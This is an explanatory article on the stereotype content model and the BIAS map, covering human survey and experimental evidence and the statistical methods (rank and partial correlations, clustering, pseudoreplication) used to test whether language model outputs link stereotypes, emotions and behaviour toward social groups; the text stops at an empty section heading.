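# Stereotypes, emotions and behaviour toward social groups in language model outputs, and the risk of discrimination

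## How stereotypes are thought to lead to emotions and behaviour

People treat the groups they look down on or resent in different ways. Americans tend to see elderly people as kind but not very capable. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) reported that US respondents rated them 3.78 out of 5 for warmth, higher than nearly every other group listed, but only 2.63 for competence. These ratings went with pity (3.23) and almost no contempt or envy. Elderly people often face social exclusion, in which others speak kindly to them but pass them over. Americans tend to see rich people as capable but cold, and to envy them. People ordinarily do business with those they envy, but may attack them when a society comes under strain.

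In 2002, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu set out the stereotype content model, a theory of why people react differently to different social groups. The BIAS map (short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes") extended the theory in 2007 to predict how people will act toward those groups. Researchers have since put the psychologists' questions to language models and looked for the same links between belief, emotion and behaviour in the answers. It is harder to tell whether such links mean that a model would itself treat disadvantaged groups worse, and the psychologists did not design their theory to answer that question.

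### Belief, emotion and treatment

A stereotype is a generalised belief about what members of a social group are like. Prejudice is an attitude or emotion toward people because of their group, and discrimination is treating people unequally for the same reason. Noba's textbook chapter *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* illustrates the differences with the example of Margaret, an 80-year-old who runs half-marathons. Someone who assumes that Margaret is frail holds a stereotype. Someone who thinks badly of her because they think badly of old people is prejudiced. Friends who leave her out of a holiday because they fear she will walk too slowly are discriminating against her.

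Stereotypes, emotions toward a group and discrimination can each occur without the others. A person can know the stereotype of the frail old woman, feel little about it, and still invite an old woman along. A manager can despise a group and still treat its members correctly because the law requires it. Noba defines discrimination as behaviour that rests on stereotyped beliefs, so its definition assumes a cause. A definition that leaves the cause open is useful for asking whether the belief leads to the treatment at all.

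Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026) argue in *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes* that computer scientists often confuse stereotypes with "bias", a looser word for any leaning for or against a person or group. They say this confusion has made some test sets inconsistent.

### Warmth and competence

Following Gordon Allport's work of 1954, social psychologists mostly treated prejudice as a uniform dislike of an out-group (a group the person does not belong to). Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that this view misses much of what people believe about one another. Someone who meets a stranger, or a group of strangers, wants to know what the others intend and whether they can carry it out.

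Warmth is how friendly, honest and well-intentioned a group seems. Competence is how able the group seems to act on its intentions. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) reviews questionnaires in which the warmth items include "good-natured", "trustworthy" and "sincere", and the competence items include "capable", "skillful" and "intelligent".

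Because warmth and competence are judged separately, a group can score high on one and low on the other, as most groups do in the US surveys. The favourable judgement does not offset the unfavourable one, and Fiske and colleagues think it often helps preserve the group's position in society. For example, calling housewives warm but incapable rewards them for deferring and excuses their lower standing, while calling a successful minority clever but cold explains its success and gives people a reason to resent it.

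Fiske and colleagues trace judgements of warmth and competence to a group's position in society. People see a group as cold when it seems to compete with them, for example for jobs or university places, and as warm when it does not. They see a group as competent when it has high status. This second inference is unreliable, because people also gain status through inheritance, opportunity and luck. A bigot could instead decide that a successful group must have cheated its way up and is really stupid. Fiske and colleagues expected people to infer competence from status anyway, because stereotypes help to justify the existing order. If the rich are seen as clever, their wealth looks deserved. In the studies that Cuddy and colleagues review, status predicts perceived competence very closely, but competition predicts coldness only moderately or weakly.

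If a group's position drives its stereotype, the stereotype should change when the position does. Cuddy and colleagues give the example of Chinese migrants to the United States. Americans saw the labourers who helped to build the railways in the 19th century as not especially competent or trustworthy. They associated later arrivals with business and technical skill, and saw them as highly competent but still not warm.

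Other psychologists propose different dimensions. Koch and colleagues argued in 2016, according to Shejole and Bhattacharyya, that people spontaneously sort groups by socio-economic power and ideology. On this account, perceived warmth is a by-product, and groups with moderate power seem warmest. Abele and colleagues kept warmth and competence but split warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. If they are right, a single warmth score can hide differences, such as that between a group people find friendly and one they find honest.

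### From stereotype to emotion

Each combination of warmth and competence is predicted to evoke its own emotion, depending on how people compare themselves with the group and whether they blame it for its position. People pity those who are worse off through no fault of their own. Cuddy and colleagues (2005) cite studies in which participants pitied people who had caught AIDS from a blood transfusion or become poor because of a natural disaster. Participants felt less pity when the cause was drug use or gambling. A group that seems incapable but well-meaning is therefore expected to evoke pity, since it would presumably do better if it could. A group that seems both incapable and ill-intentioned is seen as freeloading and is expected to evoke contempt, a term the researchers also use to cover disgust and resentment.

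People envy a successful group when its success seems to leave them worse off, and admire it when they can share in that success. The groups they admire are usually their own group, its allies or the social mainstream. Americans admire the middle class, for example, because most of them consider themselves part of it or hope to be.

Envy is hard to measure because admitting it means admitting that one has less. People tend to present it as indignation at an unfair gain instead, so a low envy score in a survey may understate how much envy they feel.

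### From emotion to behaviour

*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) extended the theory to behaviour. It classifies behaviour toward a group as facilitation, which leaves the group better off, or harm, which leaves it worse off. It also separates active behaviour, which takes deliberate effort for or against the group, from passive behaviour, which takes less effort or intention but still has consequences for the group.

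Active facilitation means deliberately helping or protecting a group, for example by promoting its members at work. Active harm means deliberately fighting or attacking a group, and ranges from insults and harassment to segregation laws and genocide. Passive facilitation means cooperating or associating with a group, often only for convenience, as when a student picks Asian American classmates for a project on the assumption that they are clever. Passive harm means excluding, neglecting or demeaning a group, and it can be serious. Cuddy and colleagues include failing to hire a group's members and limiting their access to housing and healthcare.

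| Stereotype | Predicted emotion | Predicted behaviours | Example groups in US studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High warmth, high competence | Admiration | Active facilitation and passive facilitation | Americans, middle-class people, students |
| High warmth, low competence | Pity | Active facilitation and passive harm | Elderly people, disabled people, housewives |
| Low warmth, high competence | Envy | Passive facilitation and active harm | Rich people, Asian people, Jewish people |
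| Low warmth, low competence | Contempt | Active harm and passive harm | Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients |

The whole table follows from two simpler rules. Perceived warmth governs active behaviour, so people help groups they see as warm and attack groups they see as cold. Perceived competence governs passive behaviour, so people associate with groups they see as competent and neglect groups they see as incompetent. Statisticians call these main effects because each should hold however the group is rated on the other dimension. Elderly people, who are seen as warm but not competent, should therefore get both help and neglect, and Cuddy and colleagues note that life in an institution can involve both.

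It is not obvious why warmth should lead to active behaviour and competence to passive behaviour. The argument for warmth is fairly direct. People urgently need to know whether others mean well or ill, so they respond to warmth with effort. Competence is less urgent, but that alone would explain only a weaker response, not a passive one. To explain the passivity, Cuddy and colleagues add that competence and status suggest control over resources. People attach themselves to those who have something to offer and ignore those who seem to have nothing.

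Appraisal theories of emotion hold that a person sizes up a situation, feels something and then acts. In the BIAS map, Cuddy and colleagues apply this order to groups and propose that stereotypes affect behaviour through emotions. On this view, the belief that old people are sweet and helpless affects behaviour largely by producing pity. Pity then leads people to help, but also to avoid those they pity, because it is a sad feeling and people keep away from what makes them sad. If that is right, emotions should predict behaviour better than stereotypes do. Among groups that people pity equally, differences in perceived competence should add little to predictions of who is neglected.

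Cuddy and colleagues expect people to cooperate with envied groups in normal times, and to actively harm them mainly when a society is in trouble and people look for someone to blame. Envied groups are believable culprits because people think they are both capable and ill-intentioned. Their examples include Jews in Europe, Tutsis in Rwanda and Chinese people in Indonesia.

The 2007 surveys and experiments mostly supported these predictions, but they measured behavioural tendencies (ratings of how people are inclined to act toward a group) rather than observed action.

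If people simply treat well the groups they view well, then a group's general valence (how positively or negatively people view it overall) would account for the admiration and contempt rows of the table, without separate judgements of warmth and competence. It would not account for pity and envy, because it gives no reason why people should help a group and also exclude it, or cooperate with a group and also attack it. The pitied and envied groups are therefore the real test of the theory. Cuddy and colleagues point out that warmth and competence each have a good end and a bad end, and suggest that a good–bad axis would lie at about 45 degrees to the warmth and competence axes. On their map, it would run diagonally from the contempt corner to the admiration corner.

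### What "emotion" means for a language model

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. They first train the program to predict text from an enormous body of mostly human writing, including fiction, news, conversations and forum posts. They then train it to reply as a helpful assistant. The program can already learn stereotypes in the first stage. If writers who mention a frail grandfather often mention pity and help soon afterwards, a program that learns this pattern will predict their text better than one that does not.

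Some simple programs represent each word as a position in a mathematical space, based only on which words occur together. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* explains that these positions capture the traits writers associate with a group. In 2021, Nicolas and colleagues showed that lists of warmth and competence words could be used to recover from these positions the group stereotypes that psychologists had documented. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) builds on that result. Text also contains links between emotion and behaviour. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied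 one.

None of this requires the language model to feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found patterns inside one Claude model that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what it writes, but they stress that this does not imply subjective experience. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that these patterns even function as emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions, and they see nothing comparable in the model, which they think has learned to represent emotional concepts. The study of stereotypes does not depend on settling this dispute, because a language model's "emotion" toward a group is an emotion that the model names or predicts, such as a score of 4 out of 5 for pity when a researcher asks how Americans feel about elderly people.

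Cuddy and colleagues asked their survey participants how Americans in general feel about each group and treat it, partly so that nobody had to admit to an unpopular view. The participants were therefore also describing other people's emotions, though as members of the same society they may well have shared them. A model's score is not evidence that the model shares them. Its ratings of behaviour are also predictions of how people treat a group. A model could accurately rate homeless people as frequent targets of exclusion, and then either assess a homeless job applicant as fairly as any other or mark the applicant down.

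## What studies of people found

Cuddy and colleagues tested the BIAS map in 2007 with two surveys totalling 616 people and two experiments with 350. The results supported the theory most strongly for groups that Americans either like or dislike in every respect, and least strongly for envied groups.

### The telephone survey

For the larger survey, Cuddy and colleagues dialled random telephone numbers across the 48 contiguous US states and interviewed 571 adults. They weighted the answers to match the census for gender, age, education, region and race. They chose 20 social groups, five for each combination of high or low warmth and competence, and asked each participant about four of them, one per combination. Participants rated on 5-point scales how Americans see, feel about and treat each group. Two items measured each kind of behaviour: "help" and "protect" for active facilitation, "fight"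 and "attack" for active harm, "cooperate with" and "associate with" for passive facilitation, and "exclude" and "demean" for passive harm.

Cuddy and colleagues then averaged the ratings of each group and computed group-level correlations across the 20 groups. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together perfectly, −1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. Bold type marks the links that the theory predicts.

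| Behaviour toward the group | Warmth | Competence | Admiration | Contempt | Envy | Pity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active facilitation | **.73** | .08 | **.59** | −.63 | −.06 | **.51** |
| Active harm | **−.55** | −.20 | −.35 | **.93** | **.22** | −.10 |
| Passive facilitation | .45 | **.77** | **.95** | −.46 | **.57** | −.48 |
| Passive harm | −.24 | **−.68** | −.69 | **.48** | −.39 | **.65** |

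Participants said that Americans give more help to groups seen as warm and attack them less. Perceived competence was only weakly related to either behaviour. Participants also said that Americans cooperate more with groups seen as competent and exclude them less.

Perceived warmth seems to be associated with both active and passive facilitation, although the theory says it should govern the active kind. When Cuddy and colleagues used individual participants' answers instead of group averages, warmth correlated slightly more with passive facilitation (.53) than with active facilitation (.47).

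Across both analyses, 23 of the 24 correlations that the theory predicted were statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance, but so were 15 of the 24 that it did not predict. Cuddy and colleagues point out that most of those 15 came from the individual answers, which were numerous enough for even weak links to be significant. That does not explain the five unpredicted correlations in the table above, because with only 20 groups a correlation has to reach about .44 to be significant. Three of the five could be guessed from general valence alone. Americans exclude admired groups less (−.69), and they help and cooperate less with groups they hold in contempt (−.63 and −.46). The two largest correlations in the table, .95 for admiration and .93 for contempt, are also consistent with general valence.

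The results for pity and envy are harder to explain by general liking or disliking. Pity fitted the theory's predictions. The more a group evoked pity, the more participants said Americans help it (.51) and also exclude or demean it (.65). Envy correlated with cooperation (.57), but its correlation with active harm was only .22 and not significant. With only 20 groups, that estimate is very imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.25 and .60. Across individual answers the correlation was .21, which was significant with so many participants but still weak.

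This sample also rated housewives high on both warmth and competence, although they are a standard example of a group that people see as warm but incompetent. Cuddy and colleagues checked whether housewives had raised the score by rating their own group, and found that they had not. Their best guess is that the meaning of "competence" can change with context.

### Emotions as the link between belief and behaviour

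According to the theory, stereotypes affect behaviour through emotions, and researchers test this with mediation analysis. For example, each extra point of perceived warmth might go with *a* extra points of admiration, and each extra point of admiration might go with *b* extra points of help where warmth is equal. The effect of warmth through admiration is then *a* × *b*. Admiration "fully mediates" the link between warmth and help if this product accounts for all of the link, and partially mediates it if the product accounts for only some.

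This method assumes a causal order. Someone might dislike a group first and then call it cold to justify the dislike, and the calculation could give much the same result. Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* that their mediation results depend on the order the theory assumes.

In the telephone survey, admiration fully mediated the link between warmth and active facilitation, and partly mediated the link between competence and passive facilitation. Contempt fully mediated the link between low warmth and active harm, and pity fully mediated the link between low competence and passive harm. Envy did not mediate any of the links. Emotions tended to predict behaviour more strongly than stereotypes did, in line with the theory.

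After envy failed to give the expected result, Cuddy and colleagues ran a second survey of only about 45 participants, with fewer groups and new scales for anger and fear. Anger fully mediated the link between envy and active harm. This fits their view that people attack envied groups when they blame those groups for a society's troubles, but they added anger only after envy had failed. Such ratings also cannot show whether envy leads to attacks during a crisis.

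Bye and Herrebrøden (2018), in *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, repeated the main survey with 244 Norwegians. They say that no earlier study had tested the mediation claims by replicating the original. Emotions again linked stereotypes to all four behaviours, but only one emotion did so for each behaviour, whereas the theory predicts two. They still consider the result support for the BIAS map in another culture.

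The missing emotions matter more than that verdict suggests, because the theory needs two emotions per behaviour to cover the two kinds of group each behaviour is aimed at. It says that people help some groups out of admiration and others out of pity. If a single emotion accounts for all the help that emotions can explain, the theory no longer explains why people help the other kind of group.

Findor and colleagues ran a much larger test on 1,269 ethnic Slovaks. Each participant rated either the Roma, a heavily stigmatised minority, or Slovakia's Hungarians, who have a higher status, and gave either a personal view or the view of most Slovaks. In three of the four versions of the questionnaire, contempt mediated the effect of warmth on active harm. Each extra point of warmth was associated with 0.05 to 0.2 points less active harm through lower contempt, a small effect on a 5-point scale.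 Only admiration mediated the effect of competence on passive facilitation. Active facilitation differed in that it involved two emotions, admiration and pity, in three versions. Envy again mediated no effects. Findor and colleagues add that Constantin and Cuadrado, who tested the theory on adolescents, also found one emotion per behaviour.

The theory's predictions did worst when Slovaks described how most people treat the Roma. Their ratings for "fight" and "attack" were barely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures agreement between items and has a maximum of 1, was .22, and Findor and colleagues regard .6 as acceptable. They suspect that people had conflicting norms in mind. Open hostility to the Roma is tolerated in Slovak public life, but the law forbids discrimination, and the Roma are often victims of police violence but also have a reputation as criminals. A scale this poor could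 easily miss a real link between contempt and attack, so the failure is weak evidence against the theory. The low alpha does suggest that the questions about active harm do not work equally well for every group.

### Experiments with invented groups

Real groups also differ in wealth, size and history, so to isolate the effect of the stereotype, Cuddy and colleagues gave students descriptions of a fictional immigrant group. In one experiment they varied how warm and how competent the group was said to be. Students expected a warm group to receive more help and fewer attacks than a cold one, regardless of its competence. Describing the group as competent led them to expect more cooperation and less exclusion, whether the group was warm or cold. Each difference was between 0.6 and 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), similar to the telephone survey.

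The other experiment varied the emotion that the group was said to arouse, and the students' answers matched all four predicted patterns of behaviour. The effects were smaller for envy and pity than for admiration and contempt. The students may have relied on their ordinary knowledge of these emotions. Someone who reads that people pity a group can work out that they will probably help it and keep their distance. The experiments show that the descriptions changed the behaviour students expected, but not that pity changes what people do.

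In a related experiment, Caprariello and colleagues varied an invented group's status and whether it competed with the host society. Admiration, envy and pity matched the theory's predictions. The low-status, competitive group should have aroused the most contempt, but it aroused less than either the high-status competitive group or the low-status group that did not compete. Cuddy and colleagues think that students were reluctant to report contempt for anyone, since the ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. They also cite surveys in which people did report contempt for real low-status, competitive groups, and brain scans by Harris and Fiske. In the scans, such groups activated the insula, a region linked to disgust, but not a part of the prefrontal cortex that usually responds to people.

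The split between active and passive behaviour also appeared when people judged an individual. Asbrock and Cuddy asked participants to imagine working on a course project with an assigned partner who was clever or not, and friendly or not. Participants said they would share notes with a friendly partner and would be less likely to take credit for that partner's work. They said they would take a clever partner's ideas seriously and avoid a partner who was not clever.

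In *Stereotypes, emotions, and behaviors associated with animals*, Sevillano and Fiske (2019) invented a species, the "wallon", and told 165 participants that wallons were warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. Warm, competent wallons aroused fondness and delight, while cold, incompetent ones aroused contempt and disgust. Cold, competent wallons mainly seemed threatening. Warm, incompetent wallons were expected to arouse pity, but aroused no specific emotion. Warmth still led participants to favour helping the animals over killing or trapping them, and competence led them to favour conserving the animals over letting them die off.

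That combination fits poorly with the claim that stereotypes affect behaviour through emotions. If participants wanted to help the warm, incompetent wallons without feeling anything in particular about them, the stereotype must have influenced their behaviour some other way. Sevillano and Fiske call the support mixed. In a second study, 112 participants matched 25 real species with scenarios, and the active and passive pattern held again. People may feel differently about animals than they do about one another.

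Differences within a single stigmatised category may matter too. Görzig and Ryan (2022), in *The different faces of mental illness stigma*, assigned each of 60 people to rate one of three kinds of mental illness, chosen to differ in perceived warmth and competence. Stereotypes, emotions and behavioural tendencies all differed between the three, but only about 20 people rated each one, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

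### Disputes over warmth and competence

Participants in all these studies received a list of warmth and competence words. Koch and colleagues, who proposed power and ideology as the main dimensions, object that people asked about warmth will give answers about warmth, whether or not they would have thought of it unprompted.

Supporters of the two models later ran a joint study with 2,356 people from four continents. Participants agreed less about how warm a group was than about its status or how conservative or progressive it was. This seems to be because people judge warmth by how similar a group is to themselves, and they differ from one another. The result still fits the stereotype content model's claim that people form views about warmth, but a group's average warmth score can hide a split, for instance between conservatives and progressives who each find their own side warmer.

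Researchers also disagree about whether to split warmth into morality and friendliness, which *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis* calls sociability. Morality has predicted people's overall view of a group better than sociability or competence has, apparently because a group that seems immoral also seems threatening.

Cuddy and colleagues reply that their warmth scale already includes moral words such as "trustworthy" and "sincere". They also cite Abele and Wojciszke, who had participants rate 300 trait words on several proposed dimensions. Two underlying dimensions accounted for almost 90% of the variation, and morality fell on the same one as warmth. This is good evidence that people use words for morality and warmth in similar ways, but it does not show whether they treat a dishonest group the same way as an unfriendly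 one.

Other psychologists doubt that two dimensions can capture the emotions people feel toward groups. Cottrell and Neuberg argue that people see different groups as posing different threats, and that the threat determines the emotion. On their account, Americans who see gay men as a threat to health feel disgust and pity, while those who see Mexican Americans as a threat to property feel fear and anger. Image theory, which Alexander and colleagues developed to explain how nations see one another, treats status and power as separate, whereas the stereotype content model assumes that they go together. Cuddy and colleagues defend their model as simpler, and as the one that connects beliefs, emotions and behaviour. But the model's four emotions don't include anger, which they needed to connect envy with attack.

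### What people say and what they do

Almost all of this evidence consists of ratings. The experiments, too, measured only what participants expected or imagined.

The theory can be hard to apply even when the imagined decision is a practical one. In 2004, Cuddy and colleagues asked people about management consultants and found less interest in hiring, promoting or training a working mother than a childless woman. Becoming a mother made a woman seem warmer and less competent, but only competence predicted the decisions, so the extra warmth did not help her. They class this lower interest in working mothers as passive harm, which competence should predict, but they also list hiring and promoting as examples of active facilitation, which warmth should predict. If the same decision can be classed as either, the theory does not clearly predict whether seeming warm helps a job applicant.

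In *Intergroup Relations During the Refugee Crisis*, Bye (2020) asked people about their own behaviour. In March 2016, 228 Norwegians reported what they had done about a centre for asylum seekers that had recently opened near their homes, such as volunteering to help or joining protests. The survey covered active and passive behaviours, but the answers separated only into helpful and harmful ones. Among the 128 people who gave their own opinion of asylum seekers, those who saw them as warm reported more help (.32) and less harm (−.38). Those who saw them as competent also reported less harm, and this link was about as strong (−.41). Sympathy went with much less harm (−.49) but only slightly more help (.17, not significant), although under the theory, sympathy should produce help. These links were mostly absent among the 100 people who had described how Norwegians in general see asylum seekers.

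Most of Bye's respondents reported little helpful or harmful behaviour. On a scale where 1 meant that a description fitted them very poorly, helpful behaviour averaged 2.08 and harmful behaviour 1.66. These were self-reports, and people may remember their own conduct as better than it was. The correlations compare people who judged the same group, so they do not test whether groups with different stereotypes are treated differently.

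Economic games let researchers watch people make decisions. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Impression management in distributive justice* describes experiments in which players avoided taking more than a recipient who seemed warm, and avoided ending up with less than one who seemed competent. Warmth apparently made players somewhat more generous, as the theory would suggest, while competence seems to have made them protect their own share.

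In the trust games in *Right-wing authoritarianism and stereotype-driven expectations interact in shaping intergroup trust*, participants could learn from experience as they chose whether to invest €1 or €5 with members of groups that people see as more or less warm. Those who scored low on right-wing authoritarianism (a leaning toward obedience and convention) adjusted their investments to how partners repaid them when the partners came from groups seen as colder, but not when they came from groups seen as warmer. A stereotype may therefore affect how much notice people take of what an individual does.

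*The Roles of Social Value Orientation and Anticipated Emotions* reports two Malaysian studies in which recipients' names indicated their ethnic group. Participants divided the money in the same way regardless of the recipient's group. They may have wanted to look fair, and the students in the second study may have been unusually liberal. The names may also have mattered, since people could be less willing to short-change a named person than an anonymous member of a group.

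## How the links are measured in a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the questions from the 2007 telephone survey almost unchanged and analyse the answers with the same statistical methods. The results need more careful interpretation, though, because all the ratings come from one model instead of hundreds of people.

### From prompts to a table of scores

*STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) applied the procedure to three language models. The first step is choosing the groups. Cuddy and colleagues chose 20, and *STEREOMAP* used nearly 100. A longer list gives more precise correlations, but only if its entries are distinct groups. *STEREOMAP*'s list includes "gay", "homosexuals" and "lesbians", and also "poor", "lower-class", "unemployed" and "welfare recipients". A model will probably score such near-synonyms alike, so they add less information than clearly different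 groups would. The choice of groups also affects the strength of the correlations. Including both criminals and nurses, for example, widens the range of scores, which usually makes a correlation stronger.

The researcher then asks the model to rate each group from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on a series of traits, emotions and behaviours. The answers vary from run to run because the program picks each word partly at random, so Jeoung and colleagues combined the results of ten runs. Users can often adjust the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature.

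Next, the researcher averages related items into scales. For example, "help" and "protect" form the active facilitation scale. Averaging assumes that the items in a scale measure the same thing. That assumption failed for "fight" and "attack" when Slovaks described how most people treat the Roma, and it could also fail for a model.

The result is a table with one row per group and columns for warmth, competence, four emotions and four kinds of behaviour. Researchers can also fill in some of these columns by having a model describe groups in free text and scoring the words with a dictionary.

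### Correlating across groups

Jeoung and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which measures how similarly two scales order the groups. Here are six invented groups with their scores for warmth and for how much people help them:

| Group | Warmth | Help | Warmth rank | Help rank | Difference (*d*) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
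| C | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 1.8 | 2.3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

When no two groups share a rank, the formula for *n* groups is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × the sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = .89. The two orders agree closely, differing only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. Of the 720 possible orders of six groups, only 12 match the warmth order at least this well, so chance alone would produce a ρ this high about once in 60 tries.

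The more familiar Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and comes to .88 here. Ranks are safer when the steps on a scale may not be equal. For example, moving from 1 to 2 on "attack" could mean much more than moving from 3 to 4. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so swapping two adjacent groups counts the same whether their scores are nearly equal or very different. Models often give several groups the same score. The researcher then assigns the tied groups the average of the ranks they occupy and computes a Pearson correlation on the ranks, because the short formula no longer holds.

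### Comparing clusters of groups

A correlation measures a steady trend, but the BIAS map predicts that each emotion peaks in one corner of the warmth–competence map. Suppose a model followed the theory perfectly for pity, scoring it at 4 for every warm, incompetent group and at 2 for all the others, and the list had equal numbers of groups in each corner. If warmth were coded as just high or low, its correlation with pity would be only about .58. That number alone could not distinguish this pattern from a loose tendency to pity all warm groups.

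Researchers therefore also sort the groups into clusters, usually by k-means clustering, and compare the clusters' average emotions and behaviours. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm places that many centres on the warmth–competence map. It assigns each group to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its groups, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing clusters. Jeoung and colleagues chose five clusters, following Fiske and colleagues (2002).

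The algorithm returns five clusters whether or not the groups naturally fall into five, so a "warm but incompetent" cluster is weak evidence on its own that such a grouping exists. Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether warmth differed from competence within each cluster. That test is partly circular, because the algorithm built the clusters from those same two scores. Comparing pity or exclusion between clusters is a fairer test, because the algorithm didn't use those ratings.

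### Groups, raters and repeated runs

Correlations across group averages are usually stronger than correlations across individual raters. In the telephone survey, contempt correlated with active harm at .93 across groups but .54 across individual participants, and admiration correlated with passive facilitation at .95 and .74.

The main reason is that averaging removes disagreement between raters. Suppose that the true averages for warmth and help correlate at .80 across groups, that individual opinions of a group have three times the variance of the group averages, and that a person's deviation on warmth is unrelated to their deviation on help. The correlation across individual ratings is then .80 × 1/(1 + 3) = .20. If the researcher first averages 100 raters for each group, the variance from disagreement shrinks from 3 to 3/100 and the correlation rises to .80/1.03 = .78, even though the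 raters are no more consistent than before.

Correlations can also be stronger across individuals than across groups. If some participants give generous ratings on every scale, warmth and help will correlate across individuals even where the group averages do not. This may be why the correlation between warmth and passive facilitation was slightly stronger across individuals.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a correlation between groups also holds between individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of an epidemiological study, illustrates it with 16 hypothetical individuals in four groups. Two variables correlate at .998 across the group averages but at −.07 across the individuals.

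For a language model, researchers have only the group-level correlation, because its runs differ little and are not separate people with separate opinions. When Jeoung and colleagues measured how much each model's ratings of the same group varied, the typical spread was 3 to 10% of the average rating. Researchers should therefore compare a model's correlations with the human correlations across groups. Comparing them with the weaker human correlations across individuals would make the model look more governed by stereotypes than people are, simply because of the averaging.

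The sample size for a correlation across groups is the number of groups, even if researchers collect many runs because the differences between runs are small. With 20 groups and ten runs, a spreadsheet has 200 rows. A researcher who treats every row as a separate observation will call any correlation above about .14 significant, when the correct threshold for 20 groups is about .44. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes this mistake as pseudoreplication. More runs give a better estimate of how the model rates homeless people, but they don't help establish whether the link between contempt and attack holds for a group outside the original 20.

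*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that language models are not independent of one another, partly because developers train newer models on text that older ones generated. Finding the same link in three models is better evidence than finding it in one, but weaker evidence than getting the same survey result in three unconnected countries.

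### General liking as a rival explanation

The most serious problem in interpreting these correlations is general valence, or how much people like a group overall. A model could learn a single number for each group's valence and base every answer on it. It would rate nurses as warm, competent and admired, and answer that people help and cooperate with them. It would rate criminals the opposite way on everything. The correlations would then appear even though the model had learned no specific link between warmth and help, or between contempt and attack.

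The BIAS map predicts 12 positive or negative links between six predictors (warmth, competence and four emotions) and four kinds of behaviour. A model that tracked only liking, without treating warmth and competence as separate qualities, could get 10 of these right. Liking alone gives the right direction for all four links from warmth and competence, and for all four from admiration and contempt. It can also give the right direction for one of the two links from pity. If the model treats pity as a sign of dislike, it will correctly link pity with exclusion but wrongly link it with less help. If it treats pity as a sign of liking, it will get the help right and the exclusion wrong. The same applies to envy.

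Counting correct signs is therefore a poor test. Comparing the sizes of the correlations is more informative, because if a model's outputs reflected only how much each group is liked, competence would correlate with help about as strongly as warmth does. In the telephone survey, the correlation with help was .08 for competence and .73 for warmth. The links for pity and envy are also informative.

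A partial correlation tackles the problem directly. It estimates how strongly two ratings would be related among groups that people like equally. If *r* stands for an ordinary correlation, the formula is:

partial *r* = [*r*(warmth, help) − *r*(warmth, liking) × *r*(help, liking)] / √{[1 − *r*(warmth, liking)²] × [1 − *r*(help, liking)²]}

Suppose that warmth and help correlate at .65, and that each correlates with overall liking at .80. The top of the fraction is .65 − .80 × .80 = .01, and the bottom is 1 − .64 = .36. The partial correlation is .01/.36, or about .03, so overall liking accounts for almost all of the link between warmth and help. If warmth and help had correlated at .80 instead, the partial correlation would have been about .44, and some link beyond overall liking would have remained.

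This formula requires a separate measure of liking, which is easy to get. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* obtained positivity scores for each group from the models themselves. Jeoung and colleagues asked how positively society views each group but did not control for the answers in their correlations, so their results separate specific links from general liking less cleanly than they could have.

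A single question measures liking only roughly, so the correction removes too little of its effect. If noise in the liking scores reduced both of the .80 correlations to .70, the partial correlation in the example would be .31, although the model's underlying associations with the groups would be the same.

The correction can also remove too much. Warmth strongly affects how much people like a group, and Cuddy and colleagues cite evidence that it accounts for about twice as much of the variation in overall evaluations of people as competence does. If a model has learned that people like warm groups and help the groups they like, then warmth leads to help through liking, and controlling for liking hides a real connection. A partial correlation near zero could therefore mean either that there is no real link or that the correction removed it, whereas a large one is fairly good evidence of a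 specific link.

Some recent results count against the one-number model. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate 34 regional groups. In all six, warmth and competence were negatively correlated, from −.16 for GPT-5.4 to −.56 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and five of the six correlations were significant. If liking had driven both ratings, the correlations would have been positive. These models evidently treat warmth and competence as different qualities, at least for regional groups. The correlations concern only beliefs, so the models might still base their ratings of behaviour mostly on liking.

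### Shared prompts and many tests

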